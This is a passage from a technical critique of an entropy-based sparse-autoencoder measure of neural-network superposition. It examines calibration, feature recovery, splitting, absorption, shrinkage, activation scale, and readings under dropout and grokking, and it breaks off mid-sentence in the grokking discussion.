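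Bereska and colleagues trained to convergence, though their sparsest features were ten times rarer than Bal's. If some of their models had not fully converged, the unfinished directions would have affected both the estimate and the reference value, so the correlation might not have weakened. The problem is more serious for trained networks, because if a researcher compares two of them after the same number of steps, slower learning in one could look like more superposition.

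### Correlation and calibration

An estimator can correlate highly with the reference values and still be wrong. If it always returned twice the reference value, the correlation would be 1, but it would give ψ = 2 for a network with no superposition. If it always returned half the reference value, every network with a true ψ between 1 and 2 would fall below the supposed threshold of 1.

Four other numbers would show how far the estimates are from the truth. Fitting a line, estimate = a + b × reference, gives an intercept a, which should be 0, and a slope b, which should be 1. The bias is the average of estimate minus reference. The mean absolute error is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign. The table gives all four for hypothetical estimators, assuming the reference values are spread evenly between 1 and 4.

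| Estimator | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the reference value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubles it | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Adds 1 to it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shrinks its distance from 2.5 to a tenth | 1 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.68 |

The last estimator has no bias, but it gives every network a ψ between 2.35 and 2.65.

Bereska and colleagues judge the Frobenius ratio by its calibration, objecting that its values are on the wrong scale. For their own estimate, they report in the text a correlation of 0.94 but no slope, bias or absolute error.

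Correlations also depend on how widely the tested networks' reference values vary. If the estimate equals the reference value plus random error, and the reference values are again spread evenly from 1 to 4, a correlation of 0.94 implies errors with a standard deviation of about 0.31. With the same errors, the correlation would be about 0.68 if the reference values ran only from 1 to 2. Two versions of one network often differ less than the extremes of this test, so detecting a modest change is harder than ranking the 100 toy models.

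The sensitivity tests have the same limitation. Bereska and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10, the number of input features from 8 to 32, and the dictionary size from 2 to 32 latents per neuron. The correlation stayed stable over most of these ranges. It fell when λ was 10, because that suppressed features, and when the dictionary was either too small for the features or large enough to split them. It also fell for toy models that were too small or too large to train reliably.

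They attribute these failures to the toy models or the autoencoders rather than the measure. But in practice the measure includes the autoencoder, and real networks have no reference value we could use to detect a bad autoencoder.

The correlation can also stay stable when the estimates of ψ shift. With two latents per neuron, the autoencoder for a five-neuron model has ten latents, so ψ cannot exceed 2, even when the reference value is 4. The ranking of the models might still be mostly right. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical autoencoder settings, but this works only if those settings distort ψ by the same amount in both networks, and checking that also requires calibration.

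### Do autoencoders recover a toy model's features?

Using F as a feature count assumes that each latent matches one feature. Bereska and colleagues report how well F tracks the reference values but not how well the latents match the features. Bal tested this match in a July 2026 preprint. He trained a toy model with eight neurons on 32 features of decreasing importance, each absent 95% of the time. The model represented 22 of the features and dropped the rest. He then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction, ignoring the sign. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

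| Autoencoder | Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

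Within each type of autoencoder, those with better reconstruction recovered the features less well. This is probably because the layer has only eight dimensions, so an autoencoder with nine or more active latents can rebuild an activation vector accurately from directions that match none of the features. On average, only about 1.1 of the 22 represented features are active at once, so even the sparsest autoencoders in the table used more latents than necessary.

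The 11% recovery figure for k = 13 is uncertain. Bal later retrained two of the autoencoders with a fully reproducible procedure. The one with k = 4 again recovered all 22 features, but the one with k = 13 recovered 18, or 82%, by the same criterion. He attributes the changed counts to the different weights that the new procedure reached. The rise at k = 13 is far larger than the spread of 6 percentage points across his original seeds, and he does not discuss this discrepancy. He did not retrain the L1 autoencoders, so the evidence for their trend comes from three seeds of one toy model.

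The L1 row with λ = 0.1 is the closest to Bereska and colleagues' setting. This autoencoder missed about a quarter of the features and underestimated activations. Bal kept the same latents active on each input and readjusted only their activations to minimise reconstruction error. The activations rose by 22.5% on average, and the error fell by 91%. In the TopK autoencoder, the average activation hardly changed. Shrinking every activation by the same proportion would leave the activation shares unchanged, but the L1 penalty shrinks weak activations by a larger proportion, which makes the shares less even.

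Bal also found that some latents that matched a feature almost perfectly never fired for it. In the retrained autoencoder with k = 4, this happened for two features, each pointing in the opposite direction to another feature, and the matching latent fired for that other feature instead. Bal concludes that the autoencoder had learned one latent for both. If so, F would count only one feature in every such pair, which would be a serious error because opposite pairs are so common in toy models. But latents cannot have negative activations, so one latent cannot reconstruct both directions. Bal looked only at the single best match for each feature, regardless of sign, so a slightly less well aligned latent may have handled the second feature.

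The feature count can be right even when the latents are wrong. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, an early forum post, reports that autoencoders learned combinations of features instead of the features themselves, whatever the learning rate or penalty strength. This mostly persisted even when 75% of the examples contained only one true feature. Suppose every input has one of two colours and one of two shapes, with every combination equally common. There are four features and four combinations, so F is 4 whether the latents stand for features or combinations. With three colours and three shapes, F is 6 if the latents stand for features and 9 if they stand for combinations.

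Other toy experiments were more encouraging. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained toy models with 64 features, each active 10% of the time, and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. In all of them, the latents of a TopK autoencoder matched the true feature values better than the neurons did. Recovery was still imperfect. Two models with 32 neurons, trained from different random starts, both represented nearly all 64 features, but the match between their latents was somewhat below 1. Longon and colleagues also gave the autoencoders exactly 64 latents, which required knowing the number of features in advance.

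*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical analysis by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, concludes that standard autoencoders that reconstruct activations generally fail to recover the features behind them unless those features are extremely sparse, because some features shrink and others vanish. Many of the 100 toy models were not sparse at all, so a correlation of 0.94 across them is not good evidence that the latents matched the features.

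### Larger synthetic benchmarks

Toy models with 20 or 64 independent features are small and unusually simple. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a synthetic dataset with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Its activation vectors are generated without training a network. Each is a weighted sum of known directions plus a fixed offset, so features are linear by construction. About 34 features are active at a time, and some are active far more often than others. Most features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only if a general one such as "animal" is, and specific features directly under the same general one, such as "dog" and "bird", cannot be active together. The whole set also has weaker correlations between features.

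Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on this dataset, each with 4,096 latents, and treated each latent as a detector for the feature that its direction matched best. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and has a maximum of 1. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88. Supervised classifiers, trained on the same activations with labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract.

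Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to feature recovery. The autoencoders that reconstructed activations best recovered features poorly. They select latents one at a time, each to explain as much as possible of what the earlier ones left unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases the overlap between directions, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features even less well.

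*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on the same dataset. One autoencoder explained 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between the true features and their closest latents was only 0.49. The Matryoshka design, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests but worst in *Sanity Checks*. The two papers used different recovery scores and training settings, so the ranking may depend on these.

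Neither paper computes F, but the dataset would suit a calibration test. Its features have unequal frequencies, unlike those in the 100 toy models, and the true F can be calculated from the known activations. The test would also show the effect of dictionary size, because the data contain 21.3 features per dimension, while an autoencoder with 4,096 latents cannot give a ψ above 5.3.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this dataset to check other evaluation scores, and the same method would also work for F. Besides 35 trained autoencoders, it includes a perfect one, whose latents exactly match the directions and activations of the first 4,096 features. The F of this autoencoder would be the correct value for a dictionary of that size. The difference between this value and the F of all 16,384 features would be the error due to the narrow dictionary, and the difference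 between this value and the F of a trained autoencoder would be the error due to imperfect training.

The paper also includes three deliberately broken autoencoders. Two have random weights. The third is a trained autoencoder with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so that each latent writes back the wrong direction. Shuffling ruins the reconstruction but would leave F unchanged, because F is computed only from the latents' activations. A value of F is therefore hard to interpret without at least a reconstruction score.

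### Transformers compiled from programs

Bereska and colleagues also tested the measure on networks that compute something, using Tracr, a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. They compiled two programs, one that reverses a sequence, so that "123" becomes "321", and one that sorts it. The sequences had up to five tokens, from a vocabulary of five.

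The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions. To create superposition, Bereska and colleagues forced its activations x through N dimensions with a trained matrix W:

ReLU(WᵀWx)

This is the toy model without its offsets. The training loss mostly penalised changes to the original activations at each layer and added a small penalty for changes to the output. They then measured F in the final layer using an autoencoder with 100 latents and λ = 0.1.

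At its original size, the reversal model had about 12 effective features (ψ ≈ 0.3). As compression reduced N, F stayed near 12 until N also reached about 12 and ψ reached 1. With fewer dimensions, F fell in step with N, so ψ stayed near 1 while performance deteriorated and finally collapsed. The sorting model behaved the same way, with about ten effective features.

Transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks gave the same two numbers. This is probably the best evidence in the experiment. A trained network need not organise its computation as the compiler does, so the agreement suggests that F reflects something about the task. Bereska and colleagues could have made a stronger check by comparing 12 and 10 with the number of variables in each layer, which the compiler determines, but they do not report doing so.

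They had hoped to validate the measure at several known levels of superposition, but ψ never rose above 1, so the experiment did not test the measure in the range where it is supposed to detect superposition. They still see indirect support for the measure because performance deteriorated once N fell below F, as it should if F is the number of neurons the task needs.

This is harder to assess because the appendix describes extracting activations only from compressed models with perfect accuracy. If the models with fewer than 12 dimensions were perfectly accurate, the task did not need 12 effective features; otherwise, the later fall in F comes from models that were already making errors.

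Bereska and colleagues suggest that these tasks resist superposition because their features are active too often. They give no activity rates, and a rough calculation raises doubts about this explanation. If the five tokens are equally common, a feature such as "this token is 3" is absent from 80% of positions. In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the same sparsity was enough for the network to keep four of five features in two neurons.

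If the final layer has one feature for each of the five tokens and one for each of the five positions, six dimensions could hold all ten without error. The token features would use three dimensions, as two opposite pairs and one on its own, and the position features would use the other three in the same way. Only one token feature and one position feature are active at a time, so the rest have readings of zero or below, which the ReLU removes. If the layer does have these ten features, something other than a lack of sparsity prevented the compression from finding such a solution.

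It is also possible that F was close to N only because the activations were dense. Whether density alone has this effect depends on the shape of the activations:

- If the activations vary independently and only in the positive direction along N perpendicular axes, an autoencoder can use one latent per axis. With equal activity, F = N.
- If they vary equally in both directions around zero, each axis needs two latents, because latents cannot be negative. This gives F = 2N.
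- If two features always have the value 1, one latent pointing between them can reconstruct both with less total activation than two latents, so F = 1 in two dimensions.

Density alone therefore does not guarantee that F equals N, but it can produce this result even when no program generated the activations. Real features can produce it too. When features are dense, a toy model represents only as many as it has dimensions, so it loses one feature for each dimension removed, and a correct count would decrease by the same amount as N. To distinguish these explanations, one could train the same autoencoders on random N-dimensional activations with the same means and covariances as the compressed models' activations. If F were also close to N for the random activations, the match in the compiled models would provide little information about their features.

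## How the autoencoder changes the count

F depends on the autoencoder as well as on the network, because training the autoencoder determines which latents exist and how strongly they fire. Bereska and colleagues tested the effect of one autoencoder setting, dictionary size. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. Larger dictionaries might similarly keep dividing the same activations into finer features.

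### Does a plateau reveal the network's features?

The test used networks that solve a small parity task. Each input has 12 bits in three groups of four, plus three entries that mark one group as active. The network decides whether the active group contains an odd or even number of ones. It has one hidden layer of 64 neurons. Bereska and colleagues trained autoencoders on this layer with 32 to 1,024 latents (half to 16 times the number of neurons) and λ from 0.01 to 10.

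With λ at 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, F was still growing at the largest dictionary size. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely. Bereska and colleagues take the plateau as evidence that F measures the network's own structure, and attribute the growth at 0.01 to feature splitting.

Bereska and colleagues say that changing the autoencoder's settings shifts all measurements. This suggests that the plateau's height varies among the values of λ that produce one, and so does not depend only on the network. They chose the parity task because it limits the number of meaningful features, but they do not give the limit or compare the plateau with it. The limit could be the 15 input entries, the three parities, or the 48 combinations of an active group and its four bits.

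One might expect the L1 penalty to stop splitting at some point and so produce the plateau. It does not do so if the activations can be chosen freely for each input. With unit-length columns, the length of a reconstruction x′ is at most the sum of the activations, by the triangle inequality. The loss on an input x is therefore at least

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖x′‖

If x is longer than λ/2, the smallest possible value of this expression is λ‖x‖ − λ²/4, and a single latent that points exactly along x achieves it. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation vector therefore has the lowest possible loss at every λ. The penalty depends on the amount of activation, so a latent adds nothing to the penalty on inputs where it is inactive.

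The parity task has 3 × 2¹² = 12,288 possible inputs. If the network gave each one a different activation vector, the loss could keep falling as latents were added far beyond 1,024. If it ignored the eight irrelevant bits completely, there would be only 48 different vectors, and a plateau at or below 48 would reflect what the network computes. Bereska and colleagues do not report the number of distinct activation vectors, which would help distinguish these cases.

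A real encoder is also more constrained than this argument assumes. Suppose a feature has many variants whose activation vectors share a component of length 1. Each vector also has its own component of length 0.3, at right angles to the shared component and to those of the other variants. A latent for one variant must have zero activation on the rest, which point in almost the same direction. With tied weights and unit columns, an offset large enough to ensure this leaves an activation of only 0.09 on the latent's own variant, but reconstructing that variant requires 1.04. The column would need a length of about 3.5 to make up the difference. An encoder with separate weights could use larger ones instead. Whether F levels off can therefore depend on whether the weights are tied.

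*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) shows that the problem can persist with a real encoder. Its synthetic data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin at a distance of 2 from it. The ideal autoencoder would have two latents, one per cluster. But an autoencoder with 1,000 latents pointing in random directions had a lower loss than the ideal one for every λ tested up to about 7, beyond which the ideal latents hardly fired. Autoencoders trained with many latents also used many of them. F would be 2 for the ideal autoencoder, but it could be close to 1,000 for the larger one if its latents were about equally active.

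This is an extreme case. The random spread within the clusters contributes 100 to the average squared length of a vector and the centres contribute only 4, so extra latents have a lot of noise to reconstruct. Still, it shows that raising λ does not always stop splitting.

### Splitting

The effect of splitting on F has a simple formula. Suppose k latents replace one latent with share s, each taking over an equal part of its activation. The term −s ln s in the entropy becomes

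−s ln(s/k) = −s ln s + s ln k

When the autoencoder splits a feature with share s of the distribution into k equal parts, the entropy rises by s ln k, so the effective number of features, F, is multiplied by kˢ. If the parts are unequal, their effective number takes the place of k.

Splitting an active latent therefore raises F much more than splitting a rare one. In the earlier example with three neurons, F is 3.36 and ψ is 1.12. Splitting latent A, which has a share of 0.5, into four equal parts doubles F to 6.73 and raises ψ to 2.24. Splitting latent C, which has a share of 0.125, into four raises F only to 4 and ψ to 1.33.

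In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a split of this kind in Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2. One latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They do not consider this a serious problem for interpretability, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful. But anyone counting features has to decide whether "starts with L" is one feature or two.

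### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent does not activate on some inputs that contain its feature, because a more specific latent represents that feature there too. Suppose a general feature is active alone on 5% of inputs and together with a specific feature on another 45%. The specific feature never occurs without the general one. Both have the value 1 when active, and their directions p and c are orthogonal.

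| | Average activation, general latent | Average activation, specific latent | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| Absorption, column p + c | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.38 |
| Absorption, column rescaled to length 1 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.30 |

All three autoencoders reconstruct every input perfectly, so a researcher who checked only the reconstruction error would not notice the fall in F. The L1 penalty favours absorption because an input with both features needs a total activation of 2 with separate latents, 1 with the column p + c, and √2 with the rescaled column.

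Absorption can also raise F. With unnormalised columns and equal feature values, as in the second row, it raises F if the specific feature is present in less than about 62% of the general feature's occurrences, and lowers it if the share is higher. A toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues falls below that threshold. It used four features with perpendicular directions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. The autoencoder learned one latent per feature when all four occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one. With unnormalised columns and no shrinkage, this would raise the F of the four latents from 2.93 to 3.17.

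Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In one case, a latent for words starting with "S" did not fire on "short", and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent had a large effect on the model's answer about the first letter, which disappeared when the "starts with S" component was removed from the latent's direction. So the network was using the "starts with S" feature on an input where the main latent for that feature did not fire. Language has many such hierarchies of general and specific features, and absorption can raise or lower F, so its net effect on a layer's count is hard to predict.

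Bereska and colleagues tie the encoder and decoder partly because this can prevent absorption. In the example above, absorption requires the general latent's encoder to have a negative component along c, so that the latent does not fire when the specific feature is present, but its decoder column must have no such component. Tied weights rule out this difference. Absorption also depends on the autoencoder's design. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the general latent of an ordinary autoencoder stopped firing when specific features were active, while that of a Matryoshka autoencoder kept firing. The two designs can therefore give different values of F for the same activations.

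### Merging and the number of active latents

Merging is the reverse of splitting. If two latents with shares of 0.125 each merge into one that carries their combined activation, F falls by a factor of 2^0.25. In the worked example, merging C and D this way lowers F from 3.36 to 2.83.

An autoencoder can merge features when its dictionary has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an autoencoder with a single latent trained on two features, the second of which occurs only with the first. The latent pointed mainly along the first feature but also had a component along the second, about a quarter as large, which reduced the reconstruction error. This extra component was about equally large in the encoder and the decoder, so tying their weights does not prevent this mixing.

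A strong penalty can also cause merging. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, derived a threshold for autoencoders that pay λ for each active latent, however strongly it fires. Suppose k specific features are active together and share a common component, and each also has a component of its own with squared length α². Separate latents cost kλ. A single latent for the common component costs λ and leaves an error of kα², which is cheaper if

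λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three features with α² = 0.1, the threshold is 0.15. The better of these two codes therefore has three latents at λ = 0.1 and one at λ = 0.2, although the activations are the same. Zhang calls this outcome absorption. The formula does not apply to the L1 penalty, but the example shows that the penalty alone can determine the count.

The number of latents that may be active on an input also affects what they represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. Autoencoders limited to an average of 11 active latents learned the features correctly. With a limit of 5, every latent mixed several features. With a limit of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were still correct.

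When the limit on active latents is too low, the autoencoder can reduce its error by mixing features. With five active latents, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. Training with too high a limit and then lowering it to 11 produced the correct features, but starting with too low a limit and raising it did not fully repair the latents.

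Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too few active latents. In an L1 autoencoder, λ controls this number indirectly, so the same λ could produce too few active latents for one network and too many for another. They did not compute F, and mixing does not necessarily change it much, since mixed latents can be as numerous and as evenly active as correct ones. But when latents mix features, F no longer counts the network's features, even if its value happens to be right. In their toy models, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns was lowest at the correct number of active latents. Researchers could report this similarity alongside F with little extra computation.

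### Shrinkage, weak features and dead latents

Because L1 shrinkage takes about λ/2 off each activation, a latent that fires often loses more of its total than one that reaches the same total with a few strong activations. In the worked example, if the columns have length 1 and latents that fire together are at right angles, the totals become:

| λ | A | B | C | D | F | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
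| 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.36 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 3.95 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.48 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 | 0.66 |

At λ = 0.1, shrinkage has little effect here. At λ = 1, it stops latent D from firing and moves ψ below the supposed threshold for superposition. Shrinkage can also raise F if the latent with the largest share fires often but weakly. For example, if one latent fires 100 times with an activation of 0.1 and another fires once with an activation of 5, F is 1.89. At λ = 0.1, their total activations shrink from 10 and 5 to 5 and 4.95, and F rises to almost 2.

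An autoencoder may also miss weak features because of stronger ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* examined part of the language model GPT-2 Small on sentences that name the giver and the recipient of an object. The dataset had 216 names. The autoencoders often had a latent for every recipient name, but never had more than 22 for individual giver names, over a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties. The vectors for recipients were somewhat longer than those for givers, and when the researchers shortened the recipient vectors, the number of latents for giver names rose. A change in the strength of one set of features can therefore change how many features from another set are included in F.

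Dead latents add nothing to F, but they leave fewer latents to represent features. The same paper found that between 20% and 90% of latents were dead in autoencoders trained on general text, despite a step to revive them. With a dictionary of 4N latents, ψ cannot exceed 3.2 if 20% are dead, or 0.4 if 90% are dead. Two networks measured with the same dictionary size can therefore have very different upper limits on ψ. Bereska and colleagues list no step for reviving dead latents in their published training settings.

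### The scale of the activations

The loss shows exactly how the effect of λ depends on the scale of a layer's activations. If we multiply them all by c and write each new latent activation as czᵢ, it becomes

‖cx − Σ czᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ czᵢ = c² (‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + (λ/c) Σ zᵢ)

The factor c² does not affect which solution is best, so training on the scaled activations with penalty λ is equivalent to training on the original activations with penalty λ/c. The scaling also multiplies every latent activation by c, but c cancels out of the shares.

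The table above therefore shows the effect of scale. If all activations in the layer were a tenth as large, λ = 0.1 would have the effect that λ = 1 has on the original activations, and ψ would be 0.83 instead of 1.11. The next layer could compensate with weights ten times as large, so two networks could compute the same function but have different values of ψ.

Bereska and colleagues used the same λ of 0.1 for most of their measurements, including those of adversarially trained networks, and do not mention rescaling the activations. If a training method makes a layer's activations larger, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the activations, and F may change even if the features do not. Reporting the average length of the activation vectors would at least show whether two networks differ in scale.

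*Towards Principled Evaluations* also normalised for this reason, rescaling the activations of different parts of GPT-2 Small so that one penalty strength would suit them all. A single value still did not work everywhere. The initial strength for the autoencoders trained on general text was 0.006, but some parts of the network needed 0.025 and others 0.005 to give acceptable sparsity and reconstruction.

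Rescaling to a common average length can also create a new difference between networks. Suppose k features with perpendicular directions are active on every input, each with a value of 1. Each activation vector then has length √k, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces each feature's value to 1/√k. A network with four times as many active features therefore has features half as strong, and the same λ suppresses them more. Training autoencoders at several values of λ and comparing networks at equal explained variance would be safer. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reconstructs, and it does not depend on scale. This would remove the most obvious source of unfair comparisons, although either autoencoder could still have the wrong number of active latents.

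### Random starts and random directions

Training an autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce different latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Paulo and Belrose as evidence that the latents are highly sensitive to the random start. It also cites Leask and colleagues, who argue that sparse autoencoders do not find "canonical units of analysis", meaning one privileged set of components into which activations divide. If no such set exists, an autoencoder has no single correct F to estimate.

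F can be stable even when the latents are not, because two autoencoders could find entirely different directions but spread activation equally evenly across them. The standard deviations that Bereska and colleagues report over repeated training runs measure how much F varies, not how much the latents do. A small standard deviation could even mean that F depends mostly on the dictionary size, the penalty and the data.

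*Sanity Checks* offers a way to investigate how the autoencoder changes the count, using autoencoders with random directions. Its main experiments used a layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension. In the strict control, the decoder columns kept their random initial directions while the rest of the autoencoder trained. In a milder control, the columns could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial directions. With about 160 active latents per token, the fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, the mild control 79% and the strict control 58%.

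The mild control did almost as well as the trained autoencoder on a test of interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent from examples and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. The average accuracy was 0.88 for the control and 0.90 for the trained autoencoder.

The shares of dead latents were also similar, at 0.5% with the strict control's fixed random columns and 0.1% with full training. Both autoencoders therefore had almost 32 live latents per dimension, so counting live latents hardly distinguishes learned directions from random ones. The paper does not report F, the entropy-based count. Computing F for the same autoencoders would show whether it distinguishes them better. If F were about the same with random columns as with full training, a high value would not be evidence that the autoencoder had found the network's features.

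Researchers can also train an autoencoder on an untrained network. *Sanity Checks* lists a paper by Heap and colleagues whose title reports that sparse autoencoders "can interpret randomly initialized transformers". Suppose an untrained layer with 512 neurons assigns a random vector to each of 10,000 equally common tokens. An autoencoder with one latent per token would give F = 10,000 and ψ ≈ 19.5. The layer does hold more distinct token directions than it has neurons, but the network has learned nothing. Researchers would need to know the value of ψ before training to attribute a later value to training.

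### Estimating the count from the dictionary size

In their 2022 report on taking features out of superposition, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had already explored inferring the number of features from the size of the dictionary. While there are fewer latents than features, an additional latent can represent a new feature. Once every feature has a latent, further latents should die or duplicate existing ones. The dictionary size at which this begins would then estimate the number of features. With synthetic data, one can check the latents by finding the closest one to each true feature, a method that *Sanity Checks* takes from Sharkey and colleagues.

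*Sanity Checks* ran that check on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Every autoencoder had the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A variant that fixes the number of active latents only on average over a batch explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

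When features had unequal frequencies, the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of them and the three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Having the correct number of latents therefore does not ensure that they match the features. Latents that match no feature also do not have to die or become duplicates, so the autoencoder size at which latents begin to die or duplicate depends on the design.

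The entropy measure avoids choosing that size, because rare latents contribute little to F, but it also estimates a different number. Given the published frequency distribution, perfect latents for these 3,200 unequal features would give an F of about 880. The most frequent 9% of features account for nearly 60% of the total activation. An autoencoder that recovered only these would get the largest shares roughly right. The other 40% or so would go to latents that match no feature, and F would depend on how evenly it was spread across them.

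### Are comparisons valid under identical settings?

Bereska and colleagues argue that networks can still be compared when the autoencoder settings are identical, because changing the settings shifts all measurements systematically. For example, if every latent split into three equal parts for both networks, both values of F would triple and their ratio would stay the same.

However, autoencoders with identical settings can still distort the count differently. Suppose one network has 8 equally active features and another has 16, and both autoencoders have 32 latents. If the latents divide evenly among the features, the first network gets four latents per feature and the second gets two. F is then 32 for both networks, which hides the difference between them. If the second network's features instead vary less and do not split, its F is 16 while the first network's is still 32, so the network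 with fewer features appears to have twice as many.

The parity test checked whether F converges as the dictionary grows, but all its networks had 64 hidden neurons, so it does not show whether the difference between two kinds of network stays the same. The toy-model correlations are more relevant because they held over a range of settings. However, the features in those toy models were independent and had the same distribution of values, which excludes hierarchies and means that splitting would probably differ little between networks.

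To test this directly, one could take two networks trained in different ways, rescale their activations, and measure both with several dictionary sizes, penalty strengths and random starts. If one network has the higher F in every case, the autoencoder's settings probably do not explain the difference. If the order changes with λ or the dictionary size, a comparison at λ = 0.1 and four latents per neuron cannot show which network has more features.

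## Readings under dropout, during grokking and in a language model

Bereska and colleagues also used their measure, F, in three small studies where no reference value exists. They tracked it across dropout rates, during training, and across the layers of a language model. They call these studies preliminary and exploratory, and do not report repeating them with other penalties or dictionary sizes.

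### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of neurons at every training step, so that the network cannot rely on any single one. Bereska and colleagues trained networks on the parity task from the previous section, with 16 to 128 hidden neurons and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. They used five random starts per configuration, which makes this the best replicated of the three studies. F fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50%, and it fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones.

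This may seem to conflict with Marshall and Kirchner (2024), who argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that dropout favours polysemantic neurons. A feature with a neuron to itself is lost whenever that neuron is off, while a feature spread over several neurons can survive. If polysemanticity and superposition were the same, dropout should raise F.

A layer with four neurons shows how dropout can increase polysemanticity and still lower F:

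| Neuron | One feature per neuron | Redundant code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f₁ | f₁ + f₂ |
| 2 | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
| 3 | f₃ | f₁ − f₂ |
| 4 | f₄ | f₁ − f₂ |

In the redundant code, neurons 1 and 2 have the same value, and so do neurons 3 and 4. Losing any one neuron therefore loses no information. All four neurons are polysemantic, but the layer now represents two features instead of four, and the directions of these two features are at right angles. If the features are equally active, F falls from 4 to 2.

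Bereska and colleagues explain their result by arguing that redundancy uses up capacity, so the network keeps fewer features, and that a narrow network has less capacity to spare. Marshall and Kirchner's theory also implies a loss of capacity. If dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of L layers, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)ᴸ of its capacity, while a good redundant code keeps 1 − D through all the layers. With D = 0.2 and five layers, the code without redundancy keeps 33% and the redundant code keeps 80%.

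Their experiments measured how quickly the variances along the principal axes of the activations fall off, mainly in a network that compresses and rebuilds images. At higher dropout rates, the variances fell off faster, so a few axes carried more of the total variance. This is compatible with a lower F, though the experiments did not count features.

A simpler explanation for the fall in F is that the networks learned less, since accuracy fell too. One way to solve the parity task uses four ReLU neurons for each group of bits, or 12 in all. At each training step, a dropout rate of 0.9 leaves an average of 1.6 neurons on in a layer of 16, and 12.8 in a layer of 128. Narrow networks may therefore have failed to learn some of the parities, which would also explain the effect of width.

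Bereska and colleagues suggest that the networks drop their less essential features, but parity has few of those, because a network that ignores one of the four relevant bits can do no better than guess. A network could drop only redundant features or information about the inactive groups without losing accuracy. Comparing F between networks with equal accuracy would show whether dropout makes a network encode the same computation with fewer features or makes it compute less. It would also help to know how many latents fired.

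### Grokking

A network groks when it fits its training examples early, keeps doing badly on other examples for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, which is the remainder after dividing their sum by 53. They used 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs for training and ran it for 25,000 steps, saving the network every 250 steps. At each of the 100 checkpoints, they compared F with the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity.

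The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which different weights can produce the same predictions. Take all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^κ

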